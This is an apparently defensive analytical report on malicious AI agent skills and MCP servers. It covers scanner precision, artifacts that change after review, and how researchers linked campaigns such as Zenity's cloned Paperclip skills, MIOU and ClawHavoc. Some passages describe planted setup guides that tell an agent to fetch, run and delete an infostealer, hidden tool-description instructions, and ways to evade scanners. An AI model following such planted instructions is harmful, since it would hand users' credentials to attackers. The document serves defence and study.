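| VirusTotal | 99.5% | 26% | 1 in 800 |

VirusTotal's 26% precision depends on a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is based on those four false alarms. If the rate were instead the 4.4% from Koc, Rivera and colleagues, its precision would fall to 0.8%.

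How far a flag can be trusted depends as much on the base rate as on the scanner. Liu's 0.16% is a minimum, and some collections have higher rates. At a base rate of 2%, roughly what Snyk confirmed on ClawHub in February 2026, the scanner in the worked example has a precision of 49%. The base rate is far higher among other skills from an account that has already published malware, so an analyst can take a flag on one of them much more seriously.

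A second check also helps, if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose a second scanner with the same rates examines the 2,149 flagged skills. It would flag about 144 of the malicious ones and 40 of the harmless ones, which raises precision to 78%. In practice the gain is smaller, because a harmless password manager that sets off one scanner will often set off the next. A trial run or a human reviewer is a better second check than another scanner of the same kind.

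### False alarms on unfamiliar skills

The false positive rate can vary widely between collections. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to score SKILL.md files and set the threshold to catch 99% of malicious skills. On attacks unlike those in its training data, the model still caught about 99%, but it also flagged roughly 21% of the harmless skills. They calculate a precision of 34% if one skill in ten is malicious and 4.5% if one in a hundred is. If only 0.16% of skills were malicious, precision would be below 1%. They recommend using the model to choose which skills people should review, not as an alarm.

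Those harmless skills came from the same sources as the ones in the training data. With thresholds set in the same way, the model flagged between 56% and 64% of harmless skills from new sources. One of the new sources was a set of artificial skills in matching pairs that differ only in their commands. For example, the harmless version might check free disk space, while the malicious one deletes files. Every trained version of the model flagged all 90 harmless skills and all 90 malicious ones. Training had apparently made the verdicts depend on the unfamiliar template and very little on the command. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task, flagged none of the harmless versions.

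Across all the new sources, GPT-5.5 caught 42.8% of the malicious skills and flagged 0.9% of the harmless ones. At a base rate of 0.16%, that gives a precision of about 7%, as in the worked example. But about one in 1,100 of the skills it passed would be malicious, compared with one in 12,000 in that example. Two scanners can therefore give equally reliable warnings even if one's clean verdicts are much less reliable than the other's.

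Wang, Liu and colleagues found the same problem with a simpler detector that uses only the words and word pairs in a skill. It flagged 9.4% of harmless skills when the training and test skills came from the same sources, but 62.4% when the test skills came from new sources. Its recall on the new sources stayed high, at 95.6%.

The researchers also ran three existing scanners on the new sources. Cisco's caught 2.5% of the malicious skills and NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught none, though both rarely flagged harmless ones. SkillFortify caught 25.3% but flagged 49.9% of the harmless skills, so in this test a flag from it made a skill less likely to be malicious. The researchers gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction file and switched off SkillSpector's language model, so the products may do better in normal use.

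### Why estimates range from 37.8% to 0.16%

Published figures for dangerous skills differ by a factor of more than two hundred, mainly because the people who produced them counted different things.

| Share of skills | What the figure counts | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 37.8% | Marked "suspicious" by ClawHub's automated review | Koc and colleagues, from the registry's operator and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners |
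| 36.8% | Any security flaw | Snyk, which sells security scanning |
| 26.1% | A pattern that may be a vulnerability | University researchers |
| 13.4% | At least one critical problem | Snyk |
| 10.7% | Marked "critical" by Cisco's scanner | University researchers, with a tool from Cisco, which sells security products |
| 1.9% | A malicious payload, confirmed by hand | Snyk |
| 0.3% | Marked "malicious" by ClawHub's automated review | Koc and colleagues |
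| 0.3% | Blocked as malicious | ESET, which sells security software |
| 0.16% | Harmful behaviour in a trial run, confirmed by two reviewers | Liu and colleagues, university researchers |

The 26.1% comes from an earlier study of 31,132 skills by some of the researchers who produced the 0.16%. In that study, they looked for vulnerabilities and risky patterns, which include honest mistakes. A skill that stores a password carelessly would count toward the 26.1% but not the 0.16%, so the two figures don't conflict.

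The 10.7% is not an independent estimate. In their text, Liu and colleagues give it as the share of skills that Cisco's scanner marked critical, but in their reference list they call it the tool's false positive rate on their own dataset. They calculate that even if the scanner had caught all 157 confirmed skills, at most 1.1% of its flags would have been right. With 10.7% of the collection flagged, the maximum would be 1.5%, so they probably included flags of other severities. Its flags included made-up passwords in test files and routine commands that clear a cache.

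The share of skills reported as suspect can vary widely depending on how many scanners must flag each one. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from the registry Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them (31%), but only 33 (0.12%) were flagged by all five.

They then examined 2,887 flagged cases together with the software project around each skill, to see whether the project explained the suspicious behaviour. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. This percentage covers only flagged cases, so it doesn't measure the share of all skills that are malicious. A benign-looking project also doesn't prove that a skill is safe, because an attacker can write a convincing project to go with it. Two reviewers checked 18 of the repositories by hand and considered all of them benign, but even if 5% of the repositories had been malicious, a sample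 of 18 would have contained none about 40% of the time.

"Malicious" can have more than one meaning. One of the 206 skills in ClawHub's malicious class openly helps agents get past CAPTCHAs and other bot defences. A registry may reasonably refuse to carry this skill, but it targets websites and doesn't necessarily harm the person who installs it.

Companies that sell scanners benefit when the problem looks large, and a registry benefits when it looks small. These incentives are a reason to check what each counted, not to dismiss the figures. Snyk published both its large number and its much smaller hand-confirmed one.

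### What a positive verdict supports

At realistic base rates, most flags from most scanners are false. A flag justifies delaying a connection and looking more closely, but it isn't enough to accuse a publisher. In the data from Koc and colleagues, VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills. ClawHub's final review marked 150 of these malicious, 3,228 suspicious and 1,847 clean. That review is also automated, nearly always using GPT-5.5, so its verdicts may be wrong too.

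The evidence behind a scanner's flag matters more than the label. A decoy credential arriving at an outside server is strong evidence, while a match for the word "token" is very weak evidence.

ClawHub's "suspicious" verdict means that someone should review a skill before trusting it, not that the skill is probably malicious. One example is a skill for controlling Roku television devices, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It does what it promises, but it also accepts commands through Telegram and a local channel without properly disclosing this or clearly restricting who can send them.

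### What a clean verdict and a missing record support

A clean verdict means that one scanner examined certain files in one version and found nothing it recognised as malicious. In the worked example, a clean verdict cuts the risk from one in 625 to one in 12,000. It would cut the risk only to one in 634 with the recall and false positive rate that Wang, Liu and colleagues measured for Cisco's scanner on new sources.

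The value of a clean verdict also depends on the kind of attack. VirusTotal has high recall on real malware delivery, so a clean result from it is good evidence that the scanned item is not a copy of known malware, but very little evidence that it contains no hostile instructions.

Attackers can edit a malicious skill to make a clean verdict more likely. Huang and colleagues took malicious skills that their model detected well, moved the commands from SKILL.md into a separate script and toned down the text. The model's recall fell from 99.8% to 87.0% at the high-recall threshold, and from 96.6% to 67.5% at the ordinary threshold. They didn't adapt these changes to the model's responses, but an attacker who can run the scanner privately can keep editing until the skill passes.

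A missing scan record doesn't show whether an artifact is safe or malicious. Nobody may have submitted it, the scan may have failed, or the version may be too new. In ClawHub's data, 1,580 skills had no VirusTotal result and another 233 had an outdated one. Koc and colleagues count both groups as "not positive" when measuring how often scanners agree, but warn that this doesn't mean a person has confirmed the skills are clean. Without a record, the estimated risk of a skill remains the base rate for its source.

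The phrase "no known threat" doesn't distinguish a skill that three scanners and a reviewer have examined from one that nobody has opened. Several clean results can also all be wrong. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's review marked malicious, 50 had no flag from any of the three scanners. The review had relied on other information, such as a skill's origin and moderation history. A finding of no malice also doesn't rule out unintentional flaws, like those in the abandoned Puppeteer server.

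A useful record includes the version and files the scanner examined, the date and method of the scan, and "not examined" as a separate result. Reviewers can estimate how much a clean record of this kind lowers the risk, and can spend their time on artifacts that have no record. If the record includes the file's hash, users can also check that the copy they are about to install is the one that passed.

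## Artifacts that change after they are checked

A verdict applies to the exact content that someone examined. Users and agents usually choose an artifact by its name, though, and the content behind a name can change after the check, which is called drift.

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) measured how later edits affect a working scanner that judges the short descriptions in the official MCP Registry. In late July 2026, 747 of the scanner's 18,543 verdicts (4%) applied to a description that the registry no longer published. Publishers had rewritten 368 of these descriptions after the scanner judged them. The other 379 verdicts were out of date from the start because the scanner had been reading an old copy of the registry. Only 13 of the 747 verdicts had passed their expiry date, so expiry dates are a poor substitute for comparing the judged description with the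 current one.

### How content changes under the same name

The simplest way to change an artifact after it has been checked is to publish a new release, which is how the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp could reach people who had installed a harmless version. Someone other than the usual publisher may be responsible for the malicious release. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, attackers released two malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript package with about 100 million downloads a week, by adding a single line that pulled in a malicious dependency. Plugins, which bundle skills and other add-ons for a coding agent, may not have fixed releases. Red Hat (2026) warns that without a pinned version or a hash, reinstalling a Claude Code plugin fetches whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment.

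Software can also change while its version number stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 MCP servers, all fixed at exact versions. Three tools began returning different error messages after a reinstall because their software accepted a wide range of versions of a dependency.

An MCP server can edit its tool descriptions between sessions or during one, and the threat list *MCP-38* (2026) notes that clients don't alert users when this happens. A skill's instructions can also change while its files stay the same, if it fetches them from a web address at run time. Constantin reports that AIR Security swapped the content behind a link in its harmless test skill after scanners had passed it.

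A remote server's operator can replace its code at any time without publishing anything. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) simulated servers that respond harmlessly for a set number of calls before they become malicious, so a test before connection would record only harmless responses.

Someone else can also gain control of a publisher's name. Besides receiving an old server's requests, the buyer of an expired domain could presumably publish new versions under the old publisher's name, because the official registry accepts control of a domain as proof of identity. By Bharti's figures, about 28% of the registry's names depend on a domain. The rest depend on a GitHub account, which an attacker would have to hijack. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* mentions that someone took over the repositories behind 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR says it "showed" this, so the takeover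 may have been a demonstration rather than a criminal campaign.

### The census of silent drift

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census published in September 2026, covers all 21,643 servers in the official registry that August. Only 8,900 of them had published more than one version. Kraishan compared each version with the next, for a total of 37,160 comparisons over about eleven months. Consecutive versions might be minutes or months apart.

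A server counted as changed if its description, packages or remote addresses differed. Kraishan calls a change silent if it alters the meaning or destination but leaves the identifiers the same, as when a publisher rewrites a description or moves a remote server to another host.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of those with several versions | Share of all servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 4,547 | 51.1% | 21% |
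| At least one silent change | About 3,610 | 40.6% | 17% |
| Rewritten description | 3,242 | 36.4% | 15% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% | 1.7% |

Most "silent drift" is less alarming than the term suggests. About nine in ten servers with a silent change had a rewritten registry description. According to Bharti, the registry limits these descriptions to 100 characters, and they aren't the tool descriptions that the model reads.

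Kraishan also reports that, among servers that changed, the median server did so on the day of its first release, and concludes that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that has already changed. This doesn't follow, because the median excludes servers that never changed and measures time from publication, while most users install later.

Bharti's measurements give a better idea of how quickly a check goes out of date, because they use fixed intervals. Over 89 days, three quarters of servers didn't change their registry entries. Within 30 days, about 12% of entries changed in some way and 3.3% had a new description. Entries changed roughly three to five times as often in a server's first week as in its tenth, so some of the early changes are probably publishers correcting new listings.

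Neither study shows how many of the changes were hostile. The 370 moves to another host come closest to a security problem, because a user who looks up a familiar name may now reach a stranger's machine. A host application that has stored the old address would keep using it. Kraishan writes that "most are surely routine migrations" and doesn't identify any as an attack.

Servers with silent drift also had about three times the odds of a serious security finding. Most of these findings were careless settings, such as accepting requests without a login, rather than signs of malice. The comparison doesn't adjust for the amount of code, although Kraishan found that larger projects have more findings. Projects under active development may simply have more code and more changes.

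The census also couldn't detect edits to tool descriptions or inputs, because the registry doesn't store them. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, filled part of this gap by installing 604 releases of 39 official or popular servers and retrieving each release's list of tools. They found 1,197 changes to a tool's inputs between successive releases. In 580 of these, every old request still worked, so a developer would call the change compatible. But 412 of the 580 also allowed requests that the tool had previously refused. At least 76 added or widened an input that controls what the tool acts on, where data goes or how a command runs.

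Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's machine, let the agent choose which command interpreter to use. A rule that blocks dangerous commands in one interpreter may not work in another, so an approval given for the old version doesn't obviously cover the new one. There is no sign of bad intent in this change.

### Telling maintenance from attack

Most changes made after a check are ordinary maintenance. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 84,200 skills on GitHub, each with more than three recorded edits. Even in this relatively active group, most skills received little maintenance, and the edits mainly improved what a skill did or helped agents find it.

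Chen and colleagues repeated the same requests to their 59 tools over eleven weeks, and seven tools' answers changed. Three of the seven returned new error messages, and another three reported the weather. The seventh recommended pages of Amazon's documentation. By day 55 its answers were completely different from the original ones, though its recorded version was the same. The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of the seven.

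A change is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and an analyst has to look at its content. Comparing the old and new versions line by line is much quicker than examining a whole package, and it exposes additions that would be hard to notice among thousands of lines. The analyst can then check whether the change adds a destination for data or a command that downloads code, and whether the artifact's purpose explains it. The extra line in postmark-mcp sent the user's email to someone else, whereas Desktop Commander's new input gave the user's own agent another option.

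How a release was published can also help identify malicious versions. The malicious Axios versions didn't come through the project's normal release process. A change in process only justifies a closer look, since legitimate projects change theirs too.

### Zenity's cloned skills

In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documented skills that turned malicious after gaining an audience. On July 2, an account called karli-paperclip copied the entire repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. The copied skills appeared on the registry skills.sh by July 5. They were still identical to the originals, so a check at submission would have correctly found nothing wrong.

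On July 11, the account added a setup guide to the skills, with instructions for the agent to download a script from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. On a Mac or Linux machine, the script looked in 127 places for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker. Each skill's main file, SKILL.md, only referred to the guide, which the agent was supposed to open if it needed to install Paperclip, so a scanner that read SKILL.md alone would have missed the download command.

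The skills stayed on Vercel's registry until August 2, when Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. By then the registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs.

That total almost certainly counts many installations several times. On July 11, the trending list showed 7,800 installs for the leading skill and 46,600 for all six, almost exactly six times as many. Individual skills later showed nearly 300,000 installs each. Most likely, people installed the whole set and the registry counted each skill separately, which would put the number of installations closer to 300,000.

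Even the 300,000 figure wouldn't measure the number of victims, because one person or automated system can install a set repeatedly. One skill showed 2,264 installs when the copied repository was three days old, which suggests that some of the activity was automated or fake. Some installations also predate the payload, and many agents may never have opened the setup guide. Zenity's test runs confirmed that the attacker's server was delivering a working infostealer, but Zenity doesn't know how many people lost credentials.

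The same attacker also put two malicious packages on PyPI. Other researchers detected one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills remained malicious for three weeks. More people probably watch PyPI, and the packages were malicious from their first upload, when monitoring services are most likely to look.

Zenity also found hundreds of reserved but empty package names that attackers seemed to be keeping for later, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Checking the contents of these packages can't reveal a problem while they are empty.

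### Hashing, pinning and signing

The first step against drift is to store a hash of every examined file with the verdict, so that the user's software can check its own copy before installation. A match proves, for practical purposes, that the user has the same files the analyst examined. It doesn't show that the verdict was right or cover anything the files download later. The analyst's software and the user's software must also process text the same way before hashing it. Bharti's first comparison wrongly reported 34 changed descriptions because one program removed surrounding spaces before hashing and the other didn't.

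Pinning tells the installer to accept only one particular version. A pin to a version number works only if nobody can replace the files behind that number. A pin to a hash protects against replaced files, provided that the installer checks the hash. According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), AIR disclosed in September 2026 that four major coding agents didn't confirm that the plugin code they installed was the pinned version, a flaw that Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed.

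A pin also has to cover the artifact's dependencies. Developers usually do this with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package. Pinning keeps out security fixes as well as malicious releases, so someone has to review new versions and update the pin. Otherwise the artifact will end up like the abandoned servers that Glow Labs found.

Signing is a way to check who approved the files. The publisher signs them with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files. If the user's software already has the publisher's public key, it can reject files from a stranger who has bought the publisher's old domain.

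A valid signature doesn't show good intent. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed the malicious version as easily as the harmless ones. An attacker who steals the key or takes over the system that signs releases can also produce valid signatures.

One of the PyPI packages in Zenity's case shows that a package with a verified origin can still contain code that isn't in its source repository. PyPI lets a project publish through an automated GitHub workflow, whose identity PyPI verifies in place of a password. The attacker's repository contained harmless source code, but its workflow uploaded a separately prepared package containing an infostealer. PyPI correctly verified where the upload came from, but a review of the repository's source code would have missed the infostealer. Reviewers should therefore examine the package that users download, or build one from the source code and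 compare the two.

### Comparing tool definitions at each connection

A host can also save a hash of each tool's name, description and inputs when the user approves the tool, then compare it with a new hash at every later connection. This works for remote servers too, because they have to send their tool definitions to the host. A match shows that the server still advertises the same tools.

Few products check whether a tool has changed since it was approved. Ameur and colleagues studied eight MCP clients, development kits and scanners. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked for a new approval when a tool began to accept more kinds of input. Visual Studio Code, for example, ties an approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the change. Vercel's development kit can report a changed definition, but only if the developer turns the check on.

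One likely reason is the number of questions. Ameur and colleagues calculated how often a user would have to approve an existing tool again across the releases they tested:

| When the host asks again | Questions |
|---|---|
| After any change to the tool's definition | 2,004 |
| After any change to its inputs | 1,197 |
| When the inputs may allow something new | 645 |
| When some old requests would stop working | 617 |

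The paper proposes asking for approval only when a change to a tool's inputs may allow something new. This rule would have caught all 412 changes that widened a tool's inputs while leaving old requests valid. It would ask only slightly more often than a rule that asks when old requests would fail, which misses all 412. But 645 questions over 21 months "still invite rubber-stamping", according to the paper.

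The rule also ignores descriptions, so it would miss a server that later added hidden instructions without changing its inputs. Invariant Labs' email experiment needed only such instructions. A host could catch these changes by sending every edited description to a scanner and asking the user only if the scanner flags it. In the releases tested, 807 of the 2,004 questions concerned only a description or title.

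### Checking again after a change

When an artifact's hash changes, the old verdict no longer applies, but the change alone doesn't show whether the new version is malicious. The registry or scanner should mark the artifact as unexamined and repeat the checks, though these can still produce a wrong verdict.

Bharti tested whether a scanner could save work by rechecking only the servers that had changed most often in the past. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed. Very few servers had changed their descriptions before, so the ranking could not distinguish among the rest. Roughly half of the servers that changed were new and had no history to rank.

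Bharti recommends rechecking an artifact whenever its hash changes and rechecking the whole registry periodically. For registry descriptions, hash changes would trigger about 39 rechecks a day, and a full pass spread over a week would add 2,700 a day. This is a small load for an automated scanner. Content that a skill fetches from the web is harder to monitor, because the attacker's server can send harmless text to the scanner and hostile text to the agent.

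### What a remote server does with a request

None of these measures can confirm what a remote server does, because the user can't check the hash or signature of code that runs on someone else's machine. Tool definitions can stay the same while the code behind them changes. Ameur and colleagues staged this change, and none of the rules they tested detected it.

Chen and colleagues propose a partial check based on the server's answers. When the user first approves a server, their program, ProbeID, sends it up to 512 test requests and stores the answers. Later it repeats a secret random selection and compares the new answers with the old, after removing details such as timestamps. Suppose the server now gives a different answer to a share *d* of possible requests. The chance that *m* random tests include at least one of these is:

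1 − (1 − *d*)^*m*

If the server changes 5% of its answers, 64 tests will detect this about 96% of the time. If it changes only one answer in 1,000, the same 64 tests will detect it about 6% of the time.

In an experiment with 16 agent tasks, the researchers replaced some tools with versions that gave wrong answers. Wrong answers reached the agent in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test requests did not trigger the altered behaviour. The agent appeared to complete its tasks equally well in every case, so a user might not have noticed the errors.

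The tests also have to be harmless, which makes the method awkward for tools that send email or move money. No number of tests will detect a server that answers every request correctly while keeping a copy of the user's data, because *d* is zero in that case.

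## Grouping malicious artifacts into one operation

People who publish malicious artifacts usually publish more than one. When a registry removes a skill, its author can upload a copy under a new name within minutes, so a verdict on one artifact may cover only a small part of what the same people have published. Analysts use what they learn from one malicious artifact to look for the others.

### From one artifact to the next

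In October 2025, the security company JFrog found three malicious MCP servers on PyPI. *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* (Korolevski, 2025) reports that all three had an identical payload, which opened a reverse shell to the attackers' server. A reverse shell gives access only to whoever controls the machine it connects to. Anyone who copied the code without changing the address would have given the original attackers access to the victims' machines, so the same people very likely ran all three MCP servers.

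Analysts find related artifacts by pivoting, which means taking a trait of a known artifact and searching for it elsewhere. The Diamond Model, which Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz published in 2013, is a common way to organise pivots. It describes each event in an attack as an adversary using a capability (such as malware) over infrastructure (such as a domain or an account) against a victim. An analyst who knows one of these four features can use it to look for the others. For example, an analyst who knows of a server that receives stolen data may find more malware that contacts it, and then more packages that install that malware.

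The security company Apiiro used several such pivots to investigate an operation it calls MIOU, which it described on November 26, 2026. MIOU is behind the fake exchange tools that launch an infostealer before the agent's first tool call. The tools were two MCP servers presented as a way to check a trader's volume and points on Lighter and Aster, cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points toward token giveaways. When an agent started either server, a hidden task also started, which in Apiiro's test fetched an encrypted payload about 18 seconds later, according to The Hacker News. The attack did not use hostile instructions or a flaw in the agent.

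ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports that the two servers belonged to an operation with 36 live repositories. The others were trading bots, wallet tools and "fake balance" apps.

| Feature | In the MIOU case | Where it can lead |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Apiiro names nobody | Anything else that the same people control |
| Capability | An infostealer, a clipboard hijacker and the code that launches them | Files with the same code, build or configuration |
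| Infrastructure | GitHub accounts, download domains, a server for stolen data and wallets | Repositories from the same accounts, and malware with the same addresses |
| Victim | Cryptocurrency traders who look for tools on GitHub | Other bait for the same people |

Apiiro also found that a MIOU repository came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might run. A bot had written 26,407 of the 26,511 commits (99.6%), which made the projects look active. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, forked or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked like a farm, a batch of accounts created to simulate interest.

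An analyst can list everything else these accounts have starred. The results are only candidates for the same operation, because a farm may sell stars to many customers and its accounts may star legitimate projects to look normal. The 104 commits that the bot didn't write may be more useful than the other 26,407, since a person may have written some of them.

### How strong different links are

A link between two artifacts is strong if people with no connection to each other would be unlikely to produce it.

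| What two artifacts share | How strangers could come to share it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A private key that signs releases or controls a wallet | Someone steals or sells the key | Very strong |
| A server that receives the stolen data | A malware seller runs one server for several customers | Strong |
| A build of malware that nobody sells openly | Its author sells or leaks it privately | Strong |
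| A publisher account | Someone hijacks the account | Strong for artifacts from the same period |
| An unusual piece of code | Someone copies it, or both use the same supplier | Moderate |
| Fake stars from the same accounts | Both buy from the same farm | Fairly weak |
| Wording or a style of naming | Someone copies it, or both use the same language model | Fairly weak, unless it is very distinctive |
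| An infostealer that anyone can rent | Both rent it | Weak |
| A hosting provider | Both are among its many customers | Very weak |
| An author's name in the package's own files | Anyone can type it | Almost none |

A wallet address in a clipboard hijacker links artifacts to one operation almost as well as a private key does. When the user copies a cryptocurrency address, this kind of malware replaces it with the attacker's. Only the holder of that wallet's private key can spend the money, so another criminal has no reason to use the same address. MIOU's hijacker contains 23 addresses, which had received about $49,900 at November 16 prices. Apiiro excluded transfers between the attackers' own wallets to avoid counting the same money twice, but the total still isn't an estimate of victims' losses.

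Payments can also help date an operation. The first reached these wallets in February 2026, about two months before the earliest public report that Apiiro connects to MIOU.

Shared code is harder to weigh as evidence. Apiiro took the name MIOU from labels in the operation's crypter, a program that encrypts malware to hide it from scanners. Criminals also sell crypters, so the labels alone might only identify a shared supplier. But 29 of the 36 repositories also share an unusual fallback. If the normal download address fails, they contact Cloudflare's addresses directly, without checking the security certificate that confirms a server's identity. This fallback is stronger evidence of a link than the use of Cloudflare, which delivers a large share of all web traffic. The entry for the April download address in ThreatFox (2026), a public database of indicators, lists Cloudflare as the network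 and the United States as the country. Those details describe Cloudflare and don't show who the attackers are or where they work.

Publisher accounts are useful for linking malicious artifacts only if attackers reuse them. SecurityWeek's *Network of 200 GitHub Repositories Used for Malware Infection* describes an operation with 222 repositories in 190 accounts, or fewer than 1.2 per account. All the repositories contained the same module, written in Go, which launched the infection, so the module was a far better search term than any account.

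A malicious package's author details can point to an honest programmer who had no part in it. The npm package express-session-js, which installs a remote-access trojan, lists an author, contributors and repository address copied from a genuine project. SafeDep's *Malicious npm Package express-session-js Drops Full RAT Payload* notes that the registry also keeps its own record of the publisher, which can't be faked in the package. That record showed a different account, with no other packages that an analyst could link to this one.

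Git history has the same problem. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used 10,000 Fake GitHub Repositories to Spread Trojan Malware* reports that a researcher called Orchid found a malicious copy of their own project on GitHub, including its commit history and contributor details, and then found about 10,000 similar repositories. The copied commits describe the original contributors, so only commits made after the copying can provide evidence about the attacker.

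Naming styles are sometimes distinctive enough to help link packages to one operation. Netskope tracks a group of more than 300 malicious packages, including a fake OpenClaw installer, whose names systematically use biological taxonomy, archaic Latin and medical terms. Netskope thinks the operators generated the names with AI. Another attacker could generate similar names the same way, so the malware these packages share is better evidence of a link than their naming style.

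### Why several weak links can add little

Analysts can express the strength of a link as a likelihood ratio. This is the probability that the artifacts share a trait if the same people run both, divided by the probability if different people do:

likelihood ratio = P(shared trait | same operators) / P(shared trait | different operators)

The odds that the same people run both, before considering the trait, times this ratio give the odds afterwards.

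Suppose an analyst compares a known malicious repository with another one and starts with odds of 1 to 100 that they have the same operators. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) Both repositories install the same rented infostealer. The same operators would almost certainly use it again, while 10% of other operators' malicious repositories use it. The match is therefore about 10 times as likely if the operators are the same (1 / 0.1 = 10), which raises the odds to 10 to 100, a probability of about 9%.

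A shared private key is much stronger evidence. If the chance that strangers would share it is one in 100,000, the ratio is 100,000, and the odds become 1,000 to 1, or a probability of 99.9%.

Suppose the repositories share neither of these, but four weaker traits: fake stars, commits by a bot, a cryptocurrency theme and a download address behind Cloudflare. Each trait appears in a quarter of malicious repositories from unrelated operators, so each has a ratio of 4. If the traits were independent, the analyst could multiply the ratios to get 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256, and the probability would be 72%.

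In practice, the traits probably aren't independent. Criminals copy methods that work, and a seller of fake stars may also offer fake commits. Suppose a stranger's repository with one of these traits has a 90% chance of having the second, and the same chance of having each further one. The first trait still has a ratio of 4, but each of the others has a ratio of only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. Multiplying the ratios gives about 5.5, which makes the probability about 5%. That is lower than for the rented infostealer alone, and far below 72%.

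MIOU, for instance, isn't alone in combining fake stars with a clipboard hijacker. *Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another campaign that did so and also used YouTube videos with AI narration. This resemblance doesn't show that MIOU's operators ran that campaign too, because many people who want to steal cryptocurrency through GitHub would choose the same methods.

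Nobody knows these probabilities exactly. The calculation is still useful because it makes the analyst estimate how common a trait is among unrelated artifacts and judge whether a new trait adds evidence beyond the earlier ones.

### How one build linked MIOU to an earlier campaign

In April 2026, Oliver Zehentleitner documented a malware campaign on GitHub that used the domain nailproxy.space. Its loader, a program that unpacks and starts other malware, contained the same build of the same infostealer as the fake MCP servers. The infostealer contains its own name, Beretta, which Apiiro found in no earlier report.

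This is a much stronger link than a similar theme or technique. Encrypted files can have different hashes even when they contain the same program, so an analyst has to unpack them to see the match. Beretta also seems to be private, so fewer people could have used it.

The addresses match too. On April 23, ThreatFox (2026) listed the server and port that Beretta was still sending stolen data to in November. It listed the fallback domain, spellmarketplace.club, at the same time.

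The matching addresses add less than two separate pieces of evidence would. An infostealer usually carries its server addresses in its configuration, so two copies of one build will contact the same servers. The match does make it less likely that a second group obtained the build and used it unchanged, because its stolen data would have gone to the first group. But one group could run the malware and the server while others spread it for a share of the profits, so "the same operation" may mean a core team with several distributors.

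The April entries could have protected some of the November victims. Anyone who had blocked both addresses would probably have stopped Beretta from delivering stolen passwords. The clipboard hijacker would still have worked, since it already contains the attackers' wallet addresses.

### Why Apiiro rejected the StealC label

The ThreatFox entries listed the malware as StealC, an infostealer that criminals can buy, with 100% confidence. Apiiro compared the code and disagreed, because Beretta encrypts data differently and has its own configuration format. These differences distinguish infostealers better than what they steal, since most target the same browsers and wallets. Buyers can also usually change an infostealer's settings or wrap it in a new loader, but they are less likely to rewrite its encryption.

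ThreatFox labels the server, the fallback domain and the download address as StealC in three separate entries. The entries appeared within a second of each other and all refer to Zehentleitner's article, so they reflect a single judgement, and counting them as independent confirmations would make an analyst far too confident.

The wrong StealC label could also have led analysts to merge MIOU with a different operation, FakeGit. Island reports that FakeGit used about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, over 800 of them posing as AI skills or MCP servers. Its activity with these fake AI tools peaked in April 2026, and its malware installs StealC. The wrong label made the two operations appear to share an infostealer as well as a website, a kind of bait and a period, but the last three similarities are fairly general. Even a correct StealC label would have been weak evidence of a connection,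 because many different attackers could buy StealC.

Identifying a malware family also doesn't establish who is using it. Arctic Wolf found that fake repositories impersonating 292 projects and products delivered an infostealer from a known family, but it hasn't connected the attacker to any known group.

### How researchers assembled ClawHavoc

On February 1, 2026, Koi (2026) published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi found 341 malicious skills and assigned 335 of them to a single campaign, ClawHavoc, because they used nearly identical tactics. Their instructions told the user to install a required program first. On Windows this was a password-protected archive, which scanners couldn't open. On a Mac it was a command from a text-sharing site that downloaded the infostealer Atomic Stealer (AMOS). Many of the skills' names also followed the same pattern, an ordinary word or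 phrase followed by five random characters, such as "solana-07bcb".

Shared use of AMOS is weak evidence that skills belong to one operation, since its sellers rent it out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. The server that delivered it, at 91.92.242.30, is stronger evidence. Another research group, OpenSourceMalware, grouped the skills by this shared server, according to The Hacker News (2026).

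The two methods can give different groups. Koi listed three skills as a separate "AuthTool" campaign because their fake program had a different name. But the Mac command in Koi's example from these skills also downloads from 91.92.242.30, so grouping by server would put them with the other 335. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report from a Chinese security company, dates two of the three to January 28 and 29. The mass uploads started on January 31, so the AuthTool skills may have been a trial run.

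The malware provides another possible link. Koi found the random string "jhzhhfomng" in its copy of AMOS. Antiy decrypted the configurations of several other copies and found the same string in all of them, along with the same web address. The copies differed in the file types they stole, so their hashes wouldn't have matched. The string would be a strong link if it identifies one AMOS customer, but worthless if the seller puts it in every copy. An analyst could check by looking for it in AMOS files from unrelated attacks.

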